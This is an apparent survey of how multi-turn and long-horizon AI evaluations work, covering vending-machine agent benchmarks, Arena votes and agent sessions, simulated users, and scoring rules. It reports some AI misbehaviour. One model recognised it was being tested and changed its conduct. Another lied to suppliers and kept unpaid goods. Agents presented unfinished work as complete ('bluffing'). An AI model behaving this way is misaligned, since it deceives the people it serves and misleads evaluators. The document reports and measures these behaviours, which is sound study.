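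On the reasoning questions, the spread narrowed instead, from 58 points at turn 8 to 41 at turn 32. Six of the seven models did better at turn 32 than at turn 24. Questions are probably easier at some turns in a game than at others, so these curves don't measure the effect of length alone.

Yang and colleagues tested 30 models, and their overall scores, from 25.5 to 72.4, look much like a ranking by general strength. The six Qwen3 models rank exactly in order of size. Retrieval and instruction following each make up a quarter of the total, but retrieval scores track the overall ranking much more closely (ρ = 0.96) than instruction-following scores do (ρ = 0.55). The smallest Qwen3 model came last overall but scored 46.8 on instruction following, higher than the 43.3 scored by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, which came second overall. A gap of 3.5 points over 30 games means little, but a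 general index would hardly have rated these two models as equals.

Settings mattered about as much as the choice of model. Without thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from second place to twelfth, losing 21 points.

*Beyond Prompts* (Castillo-Bolado, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) tested models on several tasks in one long conversation, switching repeatedly between them. Models generally did well on each task alone but struggled when the tasks were interleaved. Models with a short context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and a separate memory system did at least as well as models with longer windows.

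*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lets the length of the conversation vary. A simulated user moves from topic to topic, adding and changing instructions, until its patience runs out. GPT-5 came first, lasting 14 turns. Gemini 3 Pro was 5.59% behind, and the other models were further back. A test like this is harder for models to max out, because a better model gets a longer conversation. The results also show that, under strict grading, models of late 2025 were far from lasting hundreds of turns.

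### More text or more turns

At the thirtieth turn of a conversation, a model has more text to read than at the first, and it has had 29 chances to make a mistake. Long-context tests measure only how well the model reads the longer text.

Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* tested ten models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, because a model that accepts long inputs does not necessarily use them well. All ten were chosen for their strong results on a general leaderboard. In one of the five tasks, the model gets a long artificial conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, such as for a poem about tapirs, and it must reproduce a particular response, such as the second poem. Each task had 100 items. On a right-or-wrong task of that size, the highest and lowest scores among ten equally good models would typically be 15 points apart, so a small difference on one task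 is not a good reason to buy one model over another.

Much shorter texts can also cause problems. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) surrounded questions with irrelevant text and compared accuracy at 256 tokens and at 2,048 tokens, which is perhaps three pages.

| Model | Combining facts, 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Finding one fact, 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
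| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 30.5 | 63.5 | 57.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.5 | 26.0 | 54.5 | 52.0 |

Extra text nearly halved accuracy on questions that require combining facts and barely affected accuracy on the others. It had little effect on how the models compared. GPT-4.1 led at every length tested, by 4 to 9 points, and with 200 questions per test, chance could explain that much variation in the size of its lead.

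To isolate the effect of the number of turns, Yang and colleagues gave models the same game records in one message or spread over 10 or 20 turns, then asked for statistics about the quarter. Accuracy generally fell as the number of turns rose, except for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy held steady or improved slightly. A test with one long document can't detect this kind of difference between models.

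Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to the hidden markers that separate turns, which draw some of the model's attention away from the content. In one example from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attention to a relevant line of commentary fell by a factor of 2.6 between the one-turn and the 20-turn version. The 20-turn version presumably also contained the model's own earlier replies, which are at least as plausible a cause.

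Splitting a task across several turns can help. When models had to keep a running score, most did better with 10 or 20 small updates than with a whole quarter of a game at once. Two versions of o3-mini did not benefit consistently, because an early mistake in the score carried over into later turns.

If the earlier replies are free of errors, the number of turns may hardly matter. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a spoken version of MultiChallenge, gives every model a history in which people have checked all the assistant's replies. Its scores showed no meaningful relationship with the number of turns. The checked replies may even help, because they show the model how to follow the user's rules. However, these conversations were short for modern models, and Sinha and colleagues saw some decline from length alone over 100 turns.

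Coding experiments also suggest that length is only part of the problem. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) compared three-turn programming tasks with two controls, one that added long but irrelevant context and one that put all three requests into a single message. Neither explained the drop in performance on its own. The single long message lowered performance somewhat, but models still did substantially better with it than over three turns. In *FronTalk*, cutting the context that Claude 4 Sonnet could use from 30,000 tokens to 10,000 recovered only about a sixth of its lost performance.

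Long conversations require a model to keep track of long text, so people comparing models can use a long-context score to rule out those that lose track of it. The score doesn't measure how a model responds to its own mistakes.

### A year with a vending machine

The longest well-known tests give a model a job. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine, with $500 to start and a daily fee of $2. The model searches for wholesalers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages, and the score is the business's net worth at the end.

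No single step is hard, but the runs varied enormously. The table shows some of the models, each run five times, and one person who did the job for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

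Every model had at least one run that ended with less than the starting $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the others on average, but its worst run was no better than that of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model. Size was also a poor predictor of results, as GPT-4o mini's worst run beat the average for the larger GPT-4o.

In Claude's shortest run, it treated an order as delivered when it hadn't arrived, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the context window filled up. The agent's context held only the most recent 30,000 tokens, plus whatever it looked up in its notes, so after a while the text stopped growing while the number of steps kept increasing. Models still went wrong, which suggests that the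 length of the text was not the main cause. But a limited window creates its own problem, because an agent that doesn't check its notes loses old facts entirely.

Current models do much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to the earlier test, the job lasts a full simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat, deliveries arrive late, and customers demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance. The table combines Andon Labs' September leaderboard, its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and November results from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) by the Chinese news outlet 新智元. It leaves out some models.

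| Model | Average final balance, to the nearest $100 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Models still have room to improve, since Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

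O'Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 65 points. In the vending test, it came twelfth and made 58% as much as Gemini 4 Carbon. Its exact rank means little, because it is in the same crowded part of the table as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andon Labs gives a range of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's balance and ±$1,338 for Sol's, so the gap of about $1,600 between them could easily be chance. But Fable 5.2 trails the leader by almost $7,000, which is too much to dismiss as chance.

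Other comparisons agree better with general scores. GPT-6 Astra, a joint leader of version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis index, also led the September vending board. The general index on Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* puts Astra at 63.1 and Grok 4.7 at 55.0, the same order as in the vending test. Vending results also improved over time, with Grok models rising from $35 for version 4.3 to about $10,500 for version 4.7. General scores are again less dependable among the leaders. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.7 on the Artificial Analysis index but made $3,400 less, and Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5.

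Fable 5.2's result may partly reflect caution about being tested rather than ability. According to 新智元, Andon Labs reported that the model knew it was in a test and recalled details of the paper about the test. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were exam questions. It placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the result, since the model also bargained weakly and had trouble remembering things. For a user planning a long project with Fable 5.2, the memory problem matters more than the suspicion, which a real customer might never provoke.

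The balance also doesn't show how a model made its money. GPT-6 Sol's average balance was 93% of Astra's. Andon Labs never saw Astra lie, whereas Sol lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

### How much of this applies to a chat

Turn counts can be misleading. A slide from an Andon Labs talk, shown by AI Engineer (2026), lists about 2,000 turns for Vending-Bench 2 and about 10 for the customer-service tests in the τ-bench family. But most of the 2,000 are the model's own steps using software, whereas in the customer-service tests someone answers the model nearly every time.

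Backlund and Petersson saw models running a simulated vending business use their tools less as the months passed, until some stopped selling anything. A chat model can't go idle like this, because every message from the user prompts a reply, and the user can point out that an order has not arrived. But the vending agent has the same goal all year, whereas a chat user may change theirs. The results apply best to chat where both tasks require the same thing, such as keeping an accurate account of what has happened and not treating a guess as a fact. They are weak evidence of whether a model will adapt when a user changes their mind or will resist pressure, and the simulated suppliers test this only partly.

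Many newer simulations share this limitation. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that put a model in charge of a supermarket, an online shop or several shops with one warehouse, and notes that the final profit shows little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Some of these tests therefore trace gains and losses to particular actions, which would also help in scoring long conversations.

Running a business is harder with real customers. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a model run a real shop. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money as mistakes and exploitable discounts added up. The second phase went better, but the team had changed the model, instructions, tools and division of roles all at once, so nobody can tell how much the newer model contributed. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has models start businesses and sell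 to the public. The early ventures on its page were all losing money, and each had between zero and four sales, far too few to rank the models.

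## What votes and logs from real users show

Real people have cast more than nine million votes on Arena, but few of those votes are about long conversations that one model conducted from start to finish.

### Votes later in a session

Since May 2025, Arena has let visitors continue a chat after they vote, and then vote again. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which the site published under its former name, LMArena, covers votes from 17 April to 25 July 2025. About 70% of these were the first in their session, so the average session had about 1.4 votes. The longest had 118.

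Among first votes, 17.76% came from multi-turn conversations. Together, the two figures give a rough breakdown of what visitors were judging.

| What came before the vote | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| One message to one pair of models | 58% |
| Several messages to the same pair of models | 12% |
| Earlier votes on replies from other models | 30% |

Only about one vote in eight clearly compares two models on a conversation that they had conducted themselves.

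LMArena compared scores from first votes alone with scores from all votes. Counting later votes lowered the scores of all Gemini models, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. These models were current in the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old.

LMArena replaces both models after each vote and gives the new pair the winning reply as part of its history. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model gets the reply from its own side of the screen, so the two continue from different histories. A later vote therefore measures how well a model continues a conversation that other models started, which most people never ask a model to do. This weakens LMArena's interpretation of Claude's higher win rate in later votes as a sign of strength in longer conversations.

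The procedure also hides the effect of a model's own mistakes. If the winning reply contains an error that the visitor hasn't noticed, the model that made it has already been credited with the win. Both new models then continue from that reply, so the error doesn't put either at a disadvantage to the other.

To see whether the inherited replies mattered, LMArena looked at later votes where the previous winner was also a Gemini model. With this restriction, Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate fell much less from the first vote to the second than it did with all histories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell even less. In the same comparison for three OpenAI models, win rates sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

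LMArena suggests that Gemini models do better when the history comes mostly from other Gemini models. That may be true, but everyone in the Gemini-only group had just chosen a Gemini reply, so they may just like the way Gemini models write. To separate the two explanations, LMArena would have to randomly choose which reply stays in the history, instead of letting the voter choose.

### The same bias in 2026

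Newer votes show a similar advantage. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its direct chats, in which visitors normally talk to one model, into battles between two randomly drawn models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) states that these votes have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May. The battles start partway through a conversation and involve more long queries, hard prompts and code. Arena found that voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns.

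Arena now corrects for both biases when it fits the Bradley–Terry model. One way to write the correction for organisations is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γs)))

Here s is 1 if only model A comes from the organisation behind the earlier turns, −1 if only model B does, and 0 otherwise. The fit estimates γ, the size of the advantage, along with the models' coefficients. If γ were 0.2, a model that continued its own organisation's conversation would beat an equally good rival 55% of the time, and the correction would stop that advantage from raising its score.

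This makes the leaderboard fairer, but it also makes the score less representative of ordinary use, where the earlier replies nearly always come from the same model. A single γ also treats the advantage as equal for all organisations, but in the 2025 votes, a history from the same family seemed to help Gemini models more consistently than OpenAI's. If some models are better at continuing their own conversations, a person choosing a model for long chats would want the score to include that.

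### Multi-turn ranks and overall ranks

LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from autumn 2025 ranks each model overall and in seven categories, the last of which appears to be multi-turn conversation. These are the top ten models overall.

| Model | Overall rank | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 1 | 1 |
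| ChatGPT-4o | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 2 | 8 |
| o3 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 3 | 4 |

The rank correlation (ρ) between the two columns is only 0.42. But ρ is 0.99 across a wider field made up of every tenth model among the first hundred on the list. The comparisons of single-turn and multi-turn tests showed the same pattern.

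Many models share a rank because the site shows ties when confidence intervals overlap, as Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*. A category has fewer votes than the whole board, so its intervals are wider and more models tie, which tends to improve their rank. This may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking ranked 29th overall but 11th in conversation. It can't explain why GPT-5 with high reasoning and o3 ranked lower in conversation than overall.

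GPT-5 Chat, by contrast, ranked tenth overall but third in conversation. Someone who used the overall leaderboard to choose between the two versions of GPT-5 for long chats would have picked the one that ranked lower in conversation. But the conversation category probably includes votes on inherited conversations, where o3 was one of the models that did worse, so some of o3's fall may come from how the site collects votes. Arena has since released its past leaderboards by date and category, so anyone can check whether these differences persist in newer models.

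### Rankings by topic

The ranking also changes with the topic of conversation. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 of the votes from April to July 2025, which covered 53 models. The study used a language model to describe each prompt, grouped the descriptions into 400 clusters and arranged these into 53 topics. It then compared the ranking on each topic with the overall ranking.

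| Topic | Rank correlation with the overall ranking |
|---|---|
| Applied engineering, home maintenance, servers and storage | above 0.93 |
| Simple questions and quick facts | 0.76 |
| Web page development | 0.70 |
| Data processing and analysis | 0.60 |

Rankings on small topics are noisy, which lowers these correlations even though Jung and colleagues adjusted the win rates for small samples. But some of the changes are too large or too consistent to dismiss as noise. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 comparisons and lost 30. Its win rate there was more than eight standard errors from its win rate on other topics. With 53 models and 53 topics, chance might produce about eight differences of more than three standard errors, but not one as large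 as this.

These topics may also help explain the results for later votes. If people who keep chatting are more likely to be working on code or data, a model that is good at code or data will do better in later votes even if it is no better at long conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet might be an example. Arena could test this by comparing first and later votes within the same topic.

Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people choose topics, weight them and see how the ranking changes. In one scenario, a company developing a tutor for teenagers leaves out programming, which makes up about 30% of prompts. The interface would also help with long conversations if it let people select conversations by number of turns.

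### What wins a vote

Even a ranking for the right topic depends on what voters reward. Jung and colleagues identified math prompts with a definite answer and had two language models check the replies. In 23% of the cases where the checkers agreed, one reply was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right reply in only 74% of those cases, and the problems they misjudged included discounts, taxes and square roots. When both replies were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time, apparently based on style. They also picked a winner in 79% of comparisons where the prompt was just a greeting.

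A wrong discount matters more in a long conversation than in a single reply, because the user may build a budget on it. The vote will already have counted by the time anyone notices the mistake. The grant applicant from earlier might vote for a fluent draft on the third turn and discover on the twentieth that it breaks the funder's rules. Adding more votes doesn't solve this problem, because each vote records a preference at one moment.

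Voters may also prefer a model that flatters them. In the arguments about traffic lights, a real user who believed in weight sensors might well have voted for the reply that finally agreed, which the sycophancy test counts as a failure. In July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a leaderboard that considers factual accuracy as well as preference. This should help more when a model gives in on a fact than when it praises a weak business plan.

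### Two very different groups with the same rating

Haghtalab and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every voter judged perfectly. In one hypothetical population, 60% of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. Each model therefore beats any later one in the alphabet 60% of the time.

The second population has ten equal groups with more varied tastes. Every user's favourite is a, b or c, and every user ranks f fourth. Haghtalab and colleagues chose the groups' rankings so that users split 60 to 40 on each pair of models, in the same direction as in the first population. The Bradley–Terry model uses only these pairwise results, so it gives both populations the same ranking, with a first and f last.

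In the first population, the top three models are the ones that 40% of users like least, and those users' favourite is at the bottom of the list. In the second population, anyone who tries the top three will find a favourite among them.

Haghtalab and colleagues measure this problem with local stability, a concept from voting theory. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, no more than 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. For a top three, the limit is one third. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, so the list is not stable. In the second, nobody prefers an outside model to all three, so the list is stable.

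One proposed method asks each user for several comparisons and builds a list that represents large minorities better. In experiments based on Arena data, the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated local stability, while the proposed method came much closer to satisfying it. The experiments were partly synthetic because visitors don't normally cast enough votes to reveal their full rankings.

People who have long conversations could be a minority whose preferences are hidden by an overall ranking. Suppose model A wins 55% of single-turn votes against model B but only 40% of multi-turn votes. With the 2025 mix of first votes, A would win 52.3% overall and rank higher, even though people having longer conversations prefer B. A separate multi-turn ranking would reveal this, but its single score would still combine people who want a model that challenges them with people who want one that follows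 orders.

### What people do during agent sessions

Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, scores models on what happens during a session instead of on votes between two replies. The site randomly assigns a model to each session, and the visitor gives it a job, such as building a website or researching a purchase. Arena (2026) originally extracted five signals from each session's record.

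| Signal | What Arena looked for |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user praised the work more often than complaining about it |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after a failed one |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

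For each of the five signals, Arena calculated how much better the outcome was with a given model than with one drawn at random. Because models are assigned at random, easier jobs or more patient users should not systematically favour any model. Arena then averaged the five results into one "net improvement" score.

That average doesn't show which signals the models differ on. On the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 13 August, Claude Opus 5 scored +12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored +10.86%. If all five signals still counted equally, a lead of 6.7 points on one signal and ties on the other four would produce the whole difference. A user who cares about how a model responds to corrections needs to see the steerability result separately.

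These sessions are much more useful than the votes for judging long conversations, because the model has to build on its own earlier work. They can also be very long. In one week around the launch, Arena recorded 128,244 sessions, averaging about 16.5 tool calls each. About 32% of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens of input on the last turn, and 8% with at least a million. Much of that text presumably came from files and tool results, so a long session may contain few user messages. By contrast, sessions in the chat battles averaged 1.4 votes. Neither figure describes everyday chat in general, since people also visit Arena to test models. For example, Jung and colleagues found 205 versions of the question about how many r's there are in "strawberry".

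In the logs, users tend to hand over a whole job in the first message, then take back control after seeing the first response. Agents sometimes present unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing". They also sometimes push back against the user and sound firm, but they rarely hold their position. This fits the experiments in which models gave in to a persistent simulated user, and it suggests that they give in to real users too.

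Bluffing is also a problem for the leaderboard, because a user may click "approve" when a model falsely claims to have finished the work. In October 2026, Arena added an Alignment Index that checks for deceptive claims of completion, unauthorised actions and false attribution. It should catch some failures that user approvals don't reveal.

Arena has also changed how it measures steering. The original signal counted only what happened after a correction, so a model that needed no corrections got no credit. Suppose one model makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixes eight when the user objects, while another makes two mistakes and fixes one. The first would score 80% and the second 50%, although the second leaves the user with fewer problems. Since 30 September, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, and repeated corrections count more heavily against a model than a single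 one. Arena made a similar change to the bash signal in October, and many models changed rank.

In August, Arena said that a single agent leaderboard based only on performance was "no longer sufficient", and added categories and the cost per task. On 18 November, it published the Agent Arena Index, which is again one overall number. Arena publishes it alongside separate boards for alignment, work, coding, chat, task outcome, steering and tool use.

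Arena (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on this index on 6 December, with 1,432 points, 73 ahead of the next model. It also led Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November, by 107 points, but was eighth on Arena's text leaderboard from the same day, 25 points behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Points on the different boards aren't comparable, but the change in rank shows how much a model's rank depends on whether Arena asks people to compare two replies or follows them through a job. The steering board is probably the most relevant for someone planning a long collaboration, because it tracks what happens when the user has to correct the same model again.

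## How test design and scoring change which differences appear

A new scoring rule can reorder models, as it did on Arena's agent leaderboard. The designer of any multi-turn test has to choose who plays the user, whose earlier replies the model reads, how to combine several turns and several runs into one score, and who grades the replies. A buyer can ignore a choice that raises every model's score by the same amount. But some choices affect certain models much more than others, so they can widen, hide or reverse a gap between models.

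### Who plays the user

The simplest way to simulate a user is with a fixed script. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) used scripts in *DistressBench*, which tests how models respond to people who disclose thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians wrote all the user's messages in advance, so every model receives the same messages, but the script can't adapt to a model's replies. The researchers checked a sample of conversations with four models and found that at least 90% of the scripted messages still made sense after the new replies. However, nearly all of their multi-turn conversations have three user messages. In a conversation with 30, a script would soon refer to something the model never wrote, such as a draft.

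A simulated user can react, but the result then depends on which model plays the user. In the arguments about false facts, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave in more than twice as often to an inventive simulated user as to a script. Studies of τ-bench show that the choice of simulated user also affects results in ordinary customer service. This benchmark, the predecessor of τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. It gives a simulated customer a goal, such as returning an order, and gives the agent a database, tools and a company policy. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed.

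In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on the retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A buyer who compared two agents' published scores without checking which model played the customer could mistake a difference of this size for a difference between the agents.

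People are harder for an AI agent to serve than simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer on all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and it was polite three times as often. Simulated customers also tended to supply names, email addresses and order numbers at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

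By contrast, the agent did worse with a few models trained specifically to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions. Better prompting doesn't easily make simulated users more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

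Who takes part also matters. Seshadri and colleagues had people complete 18 retail tasks, chosen so that GPT-4o's average success rate with a simulated customer was 50%. With participants in the United States, it was 45.2%. The differences were larger on some groups of tasks, and went in both directions. GPT-4o succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded in three of five. Some of the first difference is to be expected, because a task with a true success rate of 10% will fail five times in a row 59% of the time. The second is harder to explain this way, although it is based on three tasks.

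The same agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. That gap is wider than the one between the best and worst simulated customers.

Neither study shows that simulated users rank agents incorrectly, since each tested only one agent with real people. *SimulatorArena*, by Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), compares nine assistants. In 909 conversations averaging about seven turns, people worked on maths problems or documents with one of the assistants and rated it. GPT-4o then played the users, and another model rated the assistants. The researchers grouped the ratings by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. Across these groups, the model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When GPT-4o also received a profile of each person's knowledge and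 writing habits, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70.

These figures may overstate how well the method works. The researchers extracted each profile from the same conversation they wanted to reproduce. Hard problems may also lower every assistant's ratings, which would raise the correlation without revealing anything about the assistants. Even if the correlation of 0.77 across a wide range of assistants is accurate, it would fall to 0.23 on a shortlist with a fifth of the spread. A simulated user can probably separate strong assistants from weak ones, but there is little evidence that it can rank assistants of similar quality.

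### Whose replies fill the history

Before grading a late reply, the tester can let each model build its own conversation history or give every model the same one. Sharing a history takes less computation and makes the models' tasks identical. It also removes the errors that a model would have made earlier in the conversation. Shared histories are common. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit that runs many multi-turn benchmarks in one format, describes seven benchmarks in detail, and only one of them feeds the model's own replies back to it.

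Ye and colleagues measured the effect on 17 model configurations in Hy-MultiTurn, the Chinese benchmark with conversations of up to 76 turns. Each model answered once with its own history and once with a history written by GPT-5.5. The last column shows how well the two rankings agree.

| Skill | Average, own history | Spread | Average, GPT-5.5's history | Spread | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint memory | 44.3 | 64.8 | 53.4 | 31.1 | 0.79 |
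| Constraint synthesis | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.4 | 53.3 | 0.91 |
| Action suppression | 56.5 | 21.7 | 55.8 | 13.9 | 0.43 |

The shared history halved the spread in constraint memory scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash rose from last place (13.8) to sixth (54.3). It scored only 18.8 when the researchers removed GPT-5.5's replies and left the user's messages, so its memory had not improved. A buyer who saw only the results with the shared history would expect Flash to remember about as well as Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 53.8.

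The low correlation for action suppression is again probably mostly noise, especially as each score here comes from a single run.

Testing a model with its own history better predicts what a customer will experience, because that is the history it will have in use. The shared history is more useful for finding out why two models differ. If the gap disappears when both continue from the same replies, it came from what they wrote earlier.

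Very long conversations make the choice harder, because people's messages make sense only as responses to the replies they received. Rein and colleagues also published 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges, in which people tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misbehave. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them. The transcripts show what can go wrong over 40 exchanges, but not whether another model would do better, since the testers would have written different messages to it.

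### Several turns, one score

A conversation with nine good replies and one disastrous one can score 90% or zero, depending on whether the tester takes the average or the minimum of the reply scores. *UniDial-EvalKit* compares such rules on Multi-IF, a test in which a user adds instructions over several turns. The tester has to choose a rule for combining the scores of the instructions within a turn, and another for combining the scores of the turns within a conversation.

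| Within a turn | Across turns | Qwen3-Max | GLM-5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 81.73 | 52.63 | 29.1 |
| Average | Minimum | 68.61 | 25.88 | 42.7 |
| Minimum | Minimum | 47.50 | 7.13 | 40.4 |

Qwen3-Max loses 34 points between the first row and the last. Using the worst turn instead of the average turn accounts for 13 of them, and failing a whole turn when the model misses one instruction in it accounts for the other 21. For GLM-5, the choice between the worst and average turn matters more.

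*UniDial-EvalKit* reports that changing the scoring rule changes the gaps between models but leaves their order fairly stable. GPT-5.4 scores 55.44 under the strictest rule, 48 points ahead of GLM-5. Under the most lenient rule, which counts only the best instruction in the best turn, GPT-5.4 scores 100 and GLM-5 scores 95.05.

The test limited every reply to 1,024 tokens, which may have lowered GLM-5's scores before they were combined. Under the second row's rule, four of the five models running in thinking mode scored below 35, while all four models running without it scored above 65. If thinking used up part of the limit, some of the models in thinking mode may have had too few tokens left to answer. In that case, the gap between Qwen3-Max and GLM-5, which both ran in thinking mode, could partly reflect how long each one thinks.

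Partial credit has a similar effect. Ye and colleagues mainly report the weighted share of requirements that a reply meets, but they also count how often a reply meets all of them. GPT-5.5 scores 77.2 on the first measure and 41.1 on the second. Hy3, a model from Tencent, scores 67.2 and 24.4, so the gap between the two models grows from 10 points to about 17. Across all 22 configurations, though, the two measures rank the models almost identically (ρ = 0.98). The weighted share is better suited to drafts that someone will check anyway, and the stricter count to replies that go straight to a customer.

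Testers can also grade only the last reply or give credit for anything the model did in any reply. In DistressBench, the last reply has to meet the clinicians' criteria by itself. Rein and colleagues tried the other rule on 1,500 judgments, and 193 changed from "not met" to "met". The clinicians' ratings agreed better with the last-reply rule, but the researchers had told them to rate the last reply, so this doesn't show which rule is right. A model that names a crisis line in its first reply and leaves it out of its third has arguably still told the user about it. But when the user is revising a document, only the latest version counts.

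### Repeated runs and pass^k

A single run can't show whether a model is dependable, and neither can the average of many. τ-bench popularised a measure that can, called pass^k (read "pass hat k"). It is the probability that a model succeeds on the same task in all of k independent runs, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

where p is the model's success rate on a task. With k = 1, this is the ordinary average.

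Suppose model A succeeds 70% of the time on every task. Model B always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the other half, so its average is also 70%.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| Model B | 70% | 58% | 51% | 50% |

A's chance of succeeding in all four runs is 0.7⁴, or 24%, and B's is the average of 1 and 0.4⁴, or 51%. A company that handles the same kind of request every day should prefer B and learn which half of the tasks to give it. Someone who can recognise a good answer and try again should prefer A, which succeeds at least once in four runs on 99% of tasks, compared with 93.5% for B. The better-known pass@k measures this chance of at least one success.

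Testers have to estimate p. If a model succeeds in c of n runs, raising c/n to the power k gives too high an answer on average. The unbiased estimate is the share of sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With three successes in four runs and k = 2, three of the six pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.50. Squaring 0.75 would give 0.56.

The unreliability that testers found when they spread tasks over several messages is related to pass^k, but pass^k is easier to interpret when a task either succeeds or fails.

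Ye and colleagues also calculated how often each model met each requirement in at least one of its three runs, on average across the three runs, and in all three. These are the results for the top four models.

| Model | At least one run | Average | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 77.2 | 67.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 69.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.1 | 74.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.2 | 73.3 | 62.0 |

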